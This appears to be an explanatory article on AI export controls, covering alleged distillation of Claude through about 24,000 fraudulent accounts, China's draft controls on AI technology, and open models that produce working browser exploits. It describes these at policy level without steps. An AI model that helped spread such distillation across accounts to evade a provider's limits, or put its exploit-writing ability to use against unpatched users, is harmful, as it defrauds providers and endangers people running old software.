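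American AI companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing ones, and close accounts that seem to be doing it. Some also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. These limits are hard to enforce because the copying can be spread across many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce.

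Export licensing is badly suited to preventing distillation, because the answers a rival collects look much like the ones ordinary customers pay for. The government could stop distillation from a hosted model by cutting off all foreign users, as it did for 18 days in June, but the American company would lose its sales to them. Foreign developers could still distil an open model on their own computers without anyone noticing.

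A company that relied entirely on distillation would always be behind, because someone has to build and release the stronger model before anyone else can train on its answers. This may be one reason open models have stayed close to the best closed ones without overtaking them.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, the Chinese government proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The proposal would ban exports of AI technology that generates and modifies malware, and require a licence for AI technology that helps find security flaws.

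China's draft revision of its list of technologies banned or restricted from export leaves out anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that a company wanting to publish a restricted AI technology as open source would automatically get a licence, almost as soon as it applied. The ministry would also take technologies off the list once they were no longer advanced.

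Beijing also differed from Washington on hosted models. Under the draft, a Chinese company does not export a model by letting foreigners use it through a website or an app, but it generally does by installing a restricted model on computers abroad. The US government had claimed in June that letting a foreigner use Fable needed an export licence.

*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, lists some of the numerical limits in the draft. They include more than 10^26 training operations, more than two trillion parameters and a rank among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter limit, even if it falls below the limit on training compute. Models trained on what the Chinese government classes as "core data" could not leave the country, whatever their size.

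Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register before they export a listed technology. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that two companies had registered within a week and could publish their models and license them abroad. The American encryption rules of January 2000 similarly let programmers put free source code on the internet if they notified the government. Under both systems, officials learn what is leaving the country but mostly allow the export.

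The ban on malware technology will be harder to apply than the exemption. K3.1 Pro is a general model that Moonshot does not sell as a hacking tool, yet it solved 81% of the tasks in a test of exploiting real flaws. If officials treat such a model as technology for finding security flaws, they will have to license much of what Chinese AI companies make. If they don't, the restriction will cover only specialised tools, which an attacker may not need.

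### What a few months are worth

Critics can argue that controls on AI models aren't worth imposing for a delay of three or four months. Governments work slowly by comparison. The Commerce Department took about seven months to accept that China made its own etching machines, and the Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to comply. By the time officials have assessed a closed model and written a rule for it, an open model may be just as good. Meanwhile, the controls will have given foreign customers a reason to try a Chinese supplier, and some may stay with it.

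An export control can also keep tools from people who need them for defence. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their software, including older systems that get little attention.

The case for valuing those months is strongest for abilities that do sudden harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an example from October 2026. When Firefox's developers repair a security flaw, the repaired code is public for a while before users receive the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the repair and attack people who still have the old version. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model released in August, did the hard part of this for six Firefox releases, producing working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

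If a browser maker learns from a closed model that such attacks are coming, four months may be long enough to start releasing fixes faster. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners first for defensive work. But a hospital or a power company can take years to replace old software, so a few months would help it much less.

The average lag may also understate the delay for the most dangerous abilities. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models at hacking, and the company chose not to publish the strongest version it could have made. If other developers did the same, open models would trail further in hacking than in ordinary programming. But DeepSeek's higher score gives little reason to expect this.

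A licence requirement for American weights would not create most of this delay either. Chinese developers are behind mainly because they have less compute and have to work out or copy what American companies did first. An American control could lengthen the delay if it kept chips from them or made closed models harder to steal or distil. Stopping an American company from publishing a model weaker than one Moonshot already gives away would add very little to the delay.
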